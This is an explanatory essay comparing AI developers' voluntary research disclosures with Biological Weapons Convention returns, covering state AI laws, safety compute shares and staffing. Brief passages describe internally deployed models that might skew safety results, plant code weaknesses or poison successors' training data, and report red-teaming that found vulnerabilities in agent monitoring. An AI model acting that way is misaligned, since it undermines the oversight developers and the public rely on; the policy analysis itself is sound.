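# Voluntary disclosure of frontier AI developers' research programmes, and what unverified declarations are worth

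## What does it mean for an AI developer to declare its research programme?

A research declaration is an organisation's own account of its research, covering what it studies, who works on it, how it divides its money and equipment, and what it publishes. States have exchanged such declarations about their biological laboratories for decades, on yearly forms under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons. Companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level ("developers"), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, began describing their research in this way only recently, and they do so unevenly. Some publish a figure or two, but no law requires any of them to describe their whole research programme.

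A developer's research programme matters to outsiders because it bears on the developer's risk posture, meaning how much risk of serious harm it accepts and what it spends and gives up to reduce that risk. Much of this depends on internal choices made long before a product exists, such as how many staff study ways to control a model and how many try to make it more capable. Developers know that outsiders have little reason to trust what they say about their risk posture. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is a yearly account of the company's work measured against its charter. In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, claims significant progress but adds that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith".

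### What outsiders can and cannot see

Developers have become more secretive about the models they sell. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts (the number of adjustable values in a model), dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Outsiders can still estimate how much computing power went into training a given model, but that reveals almost nothing about how the company divided its computing power among projects that never became products.

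Public tests of finished models don't fill the gap either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that benchmarks show a good deal about what a model can do but nothing about how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this speedup requires evidence from inside the companies.

That evidence matters more than it did, because developers now use their own models to build the next ones. Using a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release, is usually called internal deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses on models that do "privileged tasks", such as writing training code, generating training data, evaluating other models and doing safety research. A model doing these tasks could skew safety results, plant weaknesses in code or poison its successors'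 training data if it pursued aims its developer did not intend or if an attacker had compromised it. This could happen without a public release, so customers and outside testers might never have access to the model responsible.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives figures that Anthropic published on 17 September 2026. By the company's own index, its model Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that the model does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. About 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic also reported that an automatic monitor screens every action these agents take, and that it blocked about one decision in 47,000.

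Outsiders need internal access to test such claims. Between August and October 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, worked inside Anthropic with internal data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and staff interviews. According to Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. Since the range was that wide even with internal data, people who read only press releases have very little basis for judging a developer's claims.

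### One sentence, from bare claim to audit

A declaration is a developer's statement about its own present or past activities, such as "ten per cent of our research compute goes to safety". Research compute is the computing power a developer uses for research and development rather than for serving customers. If the statement said "will go" instead of "goes", it would be a commitment, which is a promise about future conduct. A declaration can be false on the day the company makes it, while a commitment can be insincere that day but is broken only later. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the September post behind the figures above, contains both. The numbers for July and August are declarations. The plan to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk teams, was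 a commitment when Anthropic published it.

With nothing attached, the ten per cent could mean several things. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of computing power on research in a quarter, 600 to train its next large model and 400 on experiments. Of the 400, 40 go to work whose only purpose is safety, and 60 to work that serves safety and capability alike, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably. The strict safety work is 10 per cent of the experiments but 4 per cent of the total. Add the mixed work and the share becomes 25 per cent of the experiments, or 10 per cent of the total. A company could publish any of these in good faith, and two quite different calculations arrive at the same ten. (The example is invented. The ambiguity isn't.)

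Anthropic's published figures are the nearest real counterpart to the running example. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research and development went to safety work. The share was about 12 per cent where AI was driving the research. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* adds that Anthropic classed work as capability research when the computing power advanced safety and capability equally, which makes the 6 per cent a conservative figure. Readers can ask other developers for the same three details: a period, a denominator and a rule for mixed cases. However, one week is a small sample, and Anthropic chose the week.

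The qualifications also get lost quickly in retelling. Ghaffary reported in the Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that between 6 and 12 per cent of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", and Scripps News used the same phrase. Monitoring means watching what the agents do, which is only one kind of safety work, so the two stories gave readers a different claim from the original. Safety research in the usual broad sense is work meant to make AI systems controllable, understandable or harder to misuse, and people dispute where it ends and capabilities research begins.

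Both the bare sentence and the sentence with a table behind it are unverified declarations, because nobody independent has compared them with the underlying records. Outside review goes further. A third party examines the claim on terms agreed with the developer, usually with limited access, and the developer can ask for redactions to the published report. For the ten per cent claim, the report might confirm that internal records are consistent with a figure close to ten, with the list of safety projects redacted. Such reviews are useful. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which the company's own staff had presumably missed. But a reviewer who sees only materials the developer selected can't confirm what the other materials show, and readers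 can't always tell whether a review was limited in this way.

Verification here means a check by someone independent who can see the underlying evidence and is free to report a mismatch. An auditor checking the ten per cent figure would pull the records of individual computing jobs, choose which weeks to examine, reclassify a sample of the projects and perhaps report seven per cent instead. The closest equivalent in AI law is the yearly audit in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the findings. The developer may, however, require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and take no notes. The public gets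 a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and as the Act is worded, the state gets a redacted copy too.

The Illinois auditor checks compliance with the Act, so the audit would cover a claim about research compute only if the developer had written it into the safety framework that the Act requires it to follow. No audit can decide whether the developer defined safety work sensibly, or whether ten per cent is enough.

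### What a declaration could cover, and who receives it

A developer could declare four kinds of information about its research. Personnel covers how many people work on what, and how that changes. Funding and compute covers how the developer divides its money and machines, including the share of compute used as the running example. Publication policy covers which findings it releases, delays or keeps to itself. Research scope covers the subjects it studies, including whether it is trying to automate its own research, and any subjects it has decided to stay out of.

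Existing proposals include items from more than one of these groups. Charnock and colleagues' list of disclosures about internally deployed models includes the share of a company's internal computing used to run them, the number and seniority of staff with access, the kinds of task the models do, and the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews.

What a developer can declare depends partly on who receives the declaration. It can give a regulator details in confidence, but whatever it tells the public it also tells its rivals. Charnock and colleagues worry that a visible shift of compute towards internal use could reveal a new training run well before release, and could push competitors to speed up their own automated research. They propose publishing summaries, delaying the sensitive parts, and sending the details to regulators or to third parties under confidentiality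 agreements. This protects the developer but leaves the public with the version that is hardest to check. Rivals can also be the intended audience, as they are under the biological weapons forms, which states exchange to reduce suspicion because they do not inspect one another.

### What the law already requires

Three American states have passed laws on the most capable models, with mostly the same wording. All apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. The earliest law, enacted on 29 September 2025 and archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve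 expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. The statutes also forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

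| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Summary of risk from internal use, filed in confidence | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state office agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agency agrees to |
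| Registration statement | None | Identity, offices, owners, contacts; renewed every two years | Identity, offices, owners; renewed yearly |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |

California's law has applied since January 2026, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed on 6 July with a law that, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), goes beyond the other two by requiring a yearly audit. The Illinois Act takes effect in 2027, but its audit requirement does not apply until 2028.

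All three statutes limit what the public learns about research by defining "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A developer therefore doesn't have to issue a transparency report for a model it uses only in-house, no matter how much of the company's research the model does. The developer must still explain in its framework how it manages the risk of internal use and send the state the periodic summaries, but the summaries are exempt from public records requests.

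The European Union's rules have a similar focus. Its AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and to keep technical documentation, including the computing power used in training, which the Commission's AI Office can request. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Charnock and colleagues note that the code's Measure 7.1 requires a developer's report on a model to describe how that model is used to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They also note that neither the code nor the California law specifies what a developer should disclose about internal deployments.

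The legal duties cover little of the four groups. No statute requires a developer to disclose staff numbers. The closest these laws come to personnel is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which requires three contact names, and in Illinois, where the auditor must assess whether the senior people in charge of compliance have the authority to do the job. On compute, the 10²⁶ threshold determines who must comply, and the European documentation covers the training of a particular model. Neither requires a developer to state how it divides its computing power or budget, so the ten per cent is entirely voluntary. Disclosing publication policy is also voluntary, because the laws require safety documents but don't require a developer to say which research findings it holds back. Research scope is the partial exception, because the confidential summaries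 and the European model reports will reveal some of what models do inside the company, though developers can still choose whether to disclose a list of research areas.

Developers have started to ask for more than this. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer sufficient. It proposes that the law require developers to report regularly on their overall risk posture, and an independent evaluator to publish a review of those reports. The proposal's summary includes no duty for developers to report staff numbers or how they divide their compute.

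New York is the state most likely to extend its list without new legislation. The RAISE Act lets the office that runs it consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. So far the office has focused on initial setup. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from late 2026, describes a registration portal that is already open and quarterly summaries due within 30 days of the quarter's end, but nothing yet on staff, budgets or compute.

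## What did unverified declarations achieve under the Biological Weapons Convention?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which came into force in 1975, has 189 member states (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2025). Its members promise never to develop, produce or keep biological weapons, but the treaty set up no inspectorate to check on them. The ban on chemical weapons has an international organisation behind it, whereas the BWC has a support unit in Geneva, which the members decided in 2022 to enlarge from three people to four.

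In 1986 the members agreed to exchange information every year to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Diplomats call this a confidence-building measure, a step meant to reduce suspicion without inspections. The first returns, in 1987, covered laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease, publications and contacts between scientists. In 1991 the members added biodefence programmes, past weapons programmes, legislation and vaccine plants. They dropped one form and trimmed others in 2011, and have not changed the forms since.

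Members still disagree about whether they have to take part. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015) treats filing as a requirement, because the 1986 decision was unanimous and said that states "are to implement" the exchange. Many governments regard it as voluntary, since the treaty text never mentions it. The head of the support unit won't call the returns declarations. In the United Nations (2025) transcript of a meeting that August, he tells delegates that the returns are not a substitute for verification and were not designed to judge compliance. Arms controllers tend to reserve "declaration" for binding statements that inspectors can test, as they do with nuclear material, but a return is an unverified declaration in the ordinary sense.

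### The biodefence form, field by field

The treaty permits defensive research, which looks a lot like offensive research. A vaccine developer needs the pathogen, and testing a detector requires releasing something for it to detect. To deal with this overlap, the second part of Form A asks each state whether it runs any biodefence programme, on its own territory or elsewhere under its control. If it does, the state describes each programme's aims, total funding, funding source, use of contractors and chain of command, and fills in a separate sheet for every facility that devotes a substantial share of its resources to the programme.

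The UN guide reprints Germany's return for 2011 as a worked example, and one sheet covers the armed forces' Institute of Microbiology in Munich. Neither the form nor its guidance explains why each field is there, so the reasons in the right-hand column below are inferred from what a weapons programme would need.

| Field | The Munich entry | How it might separate defence from offence |
|---|---|---|
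| Laboratory area by safety level | 1,258 m² at level 2, 67 m² at level 3, none at level 4 | Large-scale work on the most dangerous agents takes a lot of high-containment space |
| Staff by category | 65 people, 41 of them military; 21 scientists, 38 technicians, 6 in administration and support | Mass production takes engineers and a much bigger workforce |
| Scientific disciplines | Medicine, veterinary medicine, epidemiology, immunology and five others | A vaccine laboratory would struggle to explain a munitions specialist |
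| Funding source and split | Defence ministry, about €5 million: research 40%, development 25%, test and evaluation 25%, education and training 10% | Heavy spending on late-stage testing suggests a product close to use |
| Publication policy and the year's papers | Journals, conferences and reports to the ministry, with a list of papers | Many scientists and few papers suggest hidden work |
| Description of the work, with organisms and any outdoor aerosol studies | Detection, test kits and immune response to named bacteria; no outdoor studies | Open-air releases teach a weapons maker how an agent spreads |

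Each of these signals has an innocent explanation. An immunologist can design a vaccine or look for a way around one. A state may keep a paper secret because it describes a germ that its own masks don't stop, and outsiders can't tell this from concealment. The fields are more useful in combination. A facility with hundreds of staff, a large testing budget, outdoor trials and three papers a year would raise questions even if every entry in its declaration were true.

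Readers can also check whether the figures agree with one another. Germany's defence ministry reported total biodefence funding of about €9.13 million, with about €7.95 million going to the armed forces' own institutions and about 13 per cent of the total to contractors and other outside facilities. Subtracting the armed forces' share leaves €1.18 million, or 12.9 per cent of the total, which matches the reported figure. This suggests that someone filled in the form with care, but it is not evidence that €9.13 million was everything Germany spent.

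When a facility also does other work, a state reports only the biodefence portion, and the form has no rule for calculating it. The ten per cent claim about research compute also lacks such a rule. The form has three headings for spending, but Germany added a fourth for education and training, so a reader comparing Munich with a laboratory elsewhere would have to guess where the other state had put its training costs.

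### Who files, who publishes and who reads

*BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024) reports that no more than half of the convention's members filed returns in any year until 2021. Numbers have risen quickly since. Richard Guthrie's *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (CBW Events, 2025) gives 106 returns in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024. By 12 September 2025 the support unit had received 108 for that year, from 57 per cent of members. The number of states that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025.

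The support unit credits much of the rise to its own outreach, which included 55 training events between 2022 and August 2025. Voluntary donations largely paid for these events, and the unit warns that the gains could reverse if the donations stop. Sixty-three states, a third of the members, filed every year from 2020 to 2025, which is a steadier measure of commitment.

Member states can read one another's returns, but each state decides whether to make its own public. In 2023, according to Shearer and colleagues, 31 of 104 returns were public. (Their total is two lower than Guthrie's, perhaps because some returns arrived late.) The proportion was 35 per cent in August 2025. Some of the people they interviewed saw no reason to restrict returns, since the same governments publish similar or more sensitive information in reports to other bodies. Some states may not know that their returns are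 restricted, because they chose that option years ago and never revisited it.

The evidence on the quality of declarations is mostly expert opinion. Between May 2023 and January 2024, Shearer and colleagues held 37 interviews with 53 people from 24 countries, of whom 38 were from national delegations and 15 were independent. They coded the transcripts by theme and reported the most common topics. The sample leans towards enthusiasts, since 17 of the 23 delegation interviews were with states that file regularly and about half the invitations to delegations went unanswered. The researchers didn't check any declaration against the facts, so the study has no error rate, and it's hard to see where one could come from when nobody is entitled to check.

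Even in this sympathetic group, many interviewees worried about missing or wrong information, and they suspected certain states of leaving out or disguising banned work. They thought governments were unlikely to report anything incriminating, or anything that others couldn't already find elsewhere. They attributed some errors to innocent causes, such as different ideas of what counts as biodefence, bad translation and officials short of time. But a reader can't tell an honest mistake from deception, because the treaty has no procedure for querying a return. A few delegations said they had raised questions privately with the state concerned.

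The forms are also out of date. Interviewees pointed out that modern methods let a small team do work that once required large-scale production of a pathogen, so headcount and floor space are less informative than they were in 1991. Much worrying research now happens below the highest safety level, where a state has to describe individual laboratories only if they belong to a biodefence programme.

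Few people read the returns regularly. At a workshop for national officials in late 2024, the support unit polled about 60 of them. Twenty-nine per cent never looked at other states' returns, 30 per cent hardly ever did, 34 per cent sometimes did and 7 per cent did so regularly. These were the officials who compile returns, and intelligence services may well read more. But the support unit has no mandate to analyse the returns, and most states have no staff to spare for it. Returns are also hard to read because states can file in any of six UN languages. One interviewee recalled an estimate that translating them all manually would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half the treaty's annual budget. The support unit's website now offers machine translation.

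Shearer and colleagues conclude that the returns have made no meaningful difference to confidence in compliance, but they still recommend keeping and improving them.

### The Soviet Union filed too

The Soviet Union, which held the treaty's official copies along with the United States and Britain, was expanding its biological weapons programme around the time the ban took effect. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation set up in the early 1970s that passed for a civilian pharmaceutical and biotechnology enterprise. By most estimates the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for over a decade.

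The yearly exchange began in 1987, while the secret Soviet programme was running at full capacity. Russia told the working group in August 2025 that it had taken part every year since then, and that it volunteers more than the forms require. If so, Moscow filed declarations throughout the last years of the largest known violation of the treaty. The early forms made this easier because, until the changes of 1991, they had no section on biodefence or past weapons work. A government could hide a programme by leaving laboratories out or describing them blandly, without having to give a false answer to a direct question.

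Insiders exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the organisation's weapons work. The British and American governments protested privately to Moscow, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites, where Soviet officials restricted what it could see. In 1992 Kanatjan Alibekov, formerly Biopreparat's second-in-command, moved to the United States and gave a fuller account. He later published a memoir under the name Ken Alibek.

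By then the Soviet Union had dissolved. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme early in 1992, ordered an end to it in April, and in May conceded that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. That year Russia declared an offensive programme that had lasted until March 1992, using Form F, the new form on past programmes. American and British officials thought the declaration fell well short of what the defectors had described, especially on weapons production and Biopreparat's part in it. In September the three governments agreed on mutual visits to settle the doubts. The visits petered out in the mid-1990s, and foreign inspectors never gained access to the main military laboratories. The US State Department has complained for years that Russia's declarations since 1992 don't adequately show whether it destroyed the weapons material or converted it to peaceful use.

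The returns seem to have contributed very little to exposing the Soviet programme. The breakthroughs came from an outbreak too large to hide, from insiders who left and from governments able to press for a visit. Form F had some value afterwards, because it put a written admission on record and critics could compare its omissions with Alibekov's testimony. A false or partial declaration becomes useful once other sources reveal the truth, because it shows what the government chose to hide. Without the defectors, the Soviet returns would presumably still look like those of a cooperative member.

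### A case for the forms, and a case against

The returns are easier to defend as a way for governments to learn about their own countries than as a way to catch violators. Many delegates told Shearer and colleagues that compiling a return had taught them what their own country was doing. An official has to find out which ministries, universities and companies handle dangerous organisms, and in the process discovers gaps in the law and people who should have been talking to each other. The country benefits even if nobody else reads the return, but the official needs some authority, and the support unit reports that many have no legal power to make other ministries answer.

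States that start filing also tend to continue. Of the 128 states that had filed a first return by 2020, 88 went on to file in at least half the years that followed. Without the early adopters that had filed consistently from the first five years, the figure is 54 of 90, still a majority. The first return takes the most work, and after that officials mostly update last year's, which is also how an error gets copied forward for a decade. A return also gives other governments something specific to ask about. If a state declares one laboratory of a given size, evidence from a visitor, a satellite photograph or a former employee could later contradict the declaration.

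However, the states most likely to be cheating lose nothing by filing declarations, while honest states bear the burden of the paperwork. Some filers still accuse one another of violations. In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, claimed that the United States was breaking the treaty through more than 300 laboratories around the world. He offered no documentary evidence, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026). Russia also wants states to declare military biological work they do abroad. One of Shearer and colleagues' interviewees would have liked that information in principle, but couldn't take the proposal seriously because of its apparent motive and the risk that someone would use the answers for disinformation.

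Another worry is that weak measures crowd out strong ones, but the history is mixed. Some scholars argue that the poor quality of the early declarations helped persuade states to negotiate a binding agreement. In the 1990s the BWC Ad Hoc Group, which ran those talks, drafted a text that would have obliged every member to declare its biodefence facilities annually. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the text, leaving the voluntary forms in place. Shearer and colleagues found that many of those involved still think progress on the forms would come at the expense of verification. The researchers disagree, as does Switzerland, which has asked members to consider whether some of the forms could become the basis of a verification regime.

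### The talks in 2025 and 2026

The members reopened the question of verification in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the treaty and urged it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, which it did not do. In August 2025 there was wide support for more training and help with filing, but Iran opposed a new channel for updating the forms and wanted open sources kept out of any factual summary that the support unit might compile from the returns. Excluding them would make it harder to compare a state's filings with what is already known about it.

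CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that in February 2026 delegates were still split over whether the final text should list proposed changes to the forms. By the end of the August session they had agreed on the whole section on the returns, after a facilitator balanced proposals to change them against proposals for voluntary measures. They had also settled nearly all the sub-paragraphs on verification, but these only set out what future discussions might cover, so agreement on them would not bring inspections.

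According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), the support unit calculated that 93.5 per cent of the text was agreed or close to it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology as the hardest dispute to resolve. The last five working days are 7–11 December 2026, and a review conference follows in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

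### What writers on AI have borrowed

Much of the writing on confidence-building measures for AI starts from Cold War military practice rather than from biological weapons. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's *AI and International Stability* (2021), which deals with armed forces and accidents between them, proposes among other things an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the 1972 agreement that kept American and Soviet warships from provoking each other at sea.

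Commercial developers became involved two years later. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues, is the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI ran with a research group at Berkeley. Participants settled on six measures: crisis hotlines, sharing of incident reports, published documentation of models and systems, marking of AI-generated content, joint exercises in attacking models, and sharing of datasets and evaluations. The published documentation most resembles a BWC return, since a developer writes it about its own work, but it describes a product. None of the six is a regular account of a developer's whole research programme, with staff, budgets and subjects, which is roughly what Form A is for a biodefence programme.

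*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil et al., 2024) compares the Biological Weapons Convention with international agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons and on export controls. One of its lessons for AI is the importance of robust verification, which the Soviet case supports. However, that lesson is about what a treaty needs, and it leaves open whether a company's voluntary declaration is worth having in the meantime.

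AI disclosure differs from the BWC in several ways, some of which favour AI. The BWC relies on trust because no authority stands above its members. Governments can demand records from AI developers and punish false statements, as the new American state laws do for claims about catastrophic risk. If a company's declaration goes unchecked, it is because legislators have not yet required a check. The declarations would also be much easier to read, since perhaps a dozen companies work near the frontier and most of them publish in English. A few competent analysts could read every declaration.

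A bigger difficulty is that AI capabilities research is legal, and developers openly exist to do it. Every field in the biodefence form helps a reader judge whether the work is defence or forbidden offence. A return showing that 4 per cent of research compute went to safety would reveal no violation, because nobody has agreed on a minimum. A reader could at most compare companies or follow one company over time, and only if the definitions stayed the same.

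Commercial secrecy also matters, though perhaps less than developers would suggest. States can file details of military laboratories because most returns are shared only with other BWC members. But AI developers, unlike BWC members, are all competing to build the same product. If they shared returns only among themselves, each would be giving its plans to the rivals best able to use them, and competition authorities might investigate. It would make more sense to send a restricted version to a regulator.

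BWC declarations are also slow. Each return is due on 15 April and covers the previous calendar year. On that timetable, Anthropic would not report the jump in its index of AI-led research between February and August 2026 until April 2027. The biodefence form dates from 1991.

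## What could a developer declare about its people, money and compute?

On the biodefence form, a state is meant to declare its staff numbers, budget and floor space. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measurements of how far AI is taking over AI research and development. Three of them are a rough equivalent for AI developers: how many researchers a company has, how it divides its compute, and how much of its research budget it spends on compute. The measurements are meant to track automation, so someone judging a developer's risk posture would also need to know how much of each resource goes to safety.

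They rate how feasible each measurement is to collect and how sensitive the result would be. They suggest that governments collect the compute and spending figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry, and that outside researchers estimate headcount and compute use from public sources. The table below uses their ratings for research staff, compute's share of spending and the division of compute. The other ratings are inferences, and all the numbers in the table are invented.

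| Item | What a declaration might state | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 1,000 researchers on 30 June, by team and seniority | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Safety and capabilities staff | 80 in safety teams, plus the equivalent of 20 full-time from other teams | Moderate, because people do both | Moderate |
| Departures from safety teams | Of 80 people, 12 left the company and 5 changed teams | High | High, because readers could identify individuals |
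| Research spending | $8 billion over the year | High | Low for a listed company, higher for a private one |
| Compute as a share of research spending | 75 per cent | High | Moderate |
| Division of research compute | 6 per cent to safety in a stated period | Moderate to high | High |

### Researchers, and the agents working beside them

Chan and colleagues would count AI researchers by team and seniority, leaving out people who build products on existing models and business, operations, marketing and legal staff. Personnel departments already hold these records, so the hard part is deciding who counts as a researcher. For example, an engineer who keeps the training clusters running is hard to classify, because they don't build products or write papers but research depends on their work.

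Headcount is not very secret, since anyone can estimate it from LinkedIn profiles. Chan and colleagues would also like to see how much researchers' performance varies, because a widening gap could mean that AI tools greatly help the people who use them well. Their suggested proxies, which include completed goals, code contributions, salaries and compute budgets, are much more sensitive than headcount. Goals can reveal a research strategy, and disclosing salaries can cause resentment among staff and criticism from outside.

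Anthropic has published its total headcount in its share prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the prospectus gives a headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September 2026 and revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee over the previous twelve months. Investors want that ratio, but it doesn't show how many of the 5,300 do research, let alone safety research.

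Even a proper count of researchers is hard to interpret. A fall might mean that AI is doing more of the work and fewer people are left to check it, or it might reflect a funding squeeze or a change of strategy. A rise doesn't prove that automation has stalled. Chan and colleagues expect human researchers to become more valuable as AI assists them, so headcount could stay high as long as some essential step, such as choosing the research direction, still needs a person. The figure could therefore look reassuring until shortly before AI could do the research without people.

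A headcount also leaves out AI agents. Anthropic has about 30,000, nearly six for every employee of any kind. Mint reports that a monitoring system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, with about 50 of the most serious cases going to people. A staff declaration would be more useful if it stated how many people review these cases and how much time they have.

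Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is an attempt to measure this other workforce. Its headline figure is that the company's model, Claude, led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level that counts as "leads" in the 26 per cent figure, a human only supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work measured was at AL3 or AL4, so about two-thirds was at AL3. None had reached AL5.

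Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk in using AI to evaluate work that AI produced. The percentage also depends on how an index weights tasks. Suppose AI leads 26 tasks out of 100, and each of those would take an hour while each of the others would take forty. AI's share is then 26 per cent by number of tasks but less than 1 per cent by hours.

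Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic believes any leading developer could reproduce the index with its own data and a third party to validate it. Until one does, it's unclear which way the figures are likely to be wrong. Chan and colleagues worry that companies would understate automation for fear of government intervention. But investors might well prefer a high number. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when it published the index, and thezvi reads the prospectus as putting self-improving AI at the core of the business plan.

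### Safety staff, and the ones who leave

Chan and colleagues want headcount broken down by team, such as trust and safety or pre-training. But team names are a poor guide to who works on safety. A developer with 1,000 researchers might have 80 on safety teams, another 60 who test models for dangerous abilities and build filters against misuse, and 200 elsewhere who spend about a tenth of their time on safety problems, equivalent to 20 full-time jobs. It could report its safety staff as 8, 14 or 16 per cent of researchers, depending on which groups it counted. Payroll records would support only the first two figures. The third would need a survey or time-tracking software, which employees may not welcome.

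Still, staff numbers may be a better guide to safety effort than compute. Business Today reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. For example, a team of eighty people studying how a model could deceive its testers might use very few chips.

Developers have sometimes talked about safety staffing without giving a number. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that "more and more of the company thinks about those issues all the time", according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. Readers can't compare this claim with anything, because Altman didn't say how many people he meant, what he counted as thinking about safety or what date he was counting from. OpenAI was more specific about compute in 2023, when it pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had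 secured by then to a safety team.

Departures are not among Chan and colleagues' fourteen measurements, though they are easy to count. A developer could usefully declare how many people were in its safety teams at the start of a period, and how many then left the company, moved to other teams or joined. Suppose a developer starts the year with 80 safety researchers. Twelve leave, five move to other work and 30 join, so the year ends with 93. The developer can truthfully announce that its safety staff grew by 16 per cent, even though about a fifth of the original researchers are no longer in the safety teams. The equivalent rate for other researchers would show whether that was unusual.

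The reasons people leave are harder to state. They leave for money, family, boredom or a disagreement about risk, often for more than one of these, and a developer that classified its own departures would have an interest in the result. With teams this small, a table of reasons would also come close to naming individuals. A declaration could instead leave reasons out and state whether any agreement restricts what former staff may say in public.

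At present the information comes from the people themselves. Ghaffary reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Davis records in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved* that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, replied that he agreed with Coxon that people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Hubinger put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A table of departures would have shown one resignation and omitted Hubinger, who stayed.

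### Research spending and the ratio of compute to labour

Research spending is probably the easiest item to state, because companies already track it for budgets and tax. Chan and colleagues point out that standard tax definitions of research and development could make the figures comparable between companies. The measurement they propose is the share of that spending that goes on compute:

compute costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending × 100

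A developer could declare what share of its total spending, including pay, goes to compute. That share should rise as AI takes over work that people used to do and money moves from salaries to compute.

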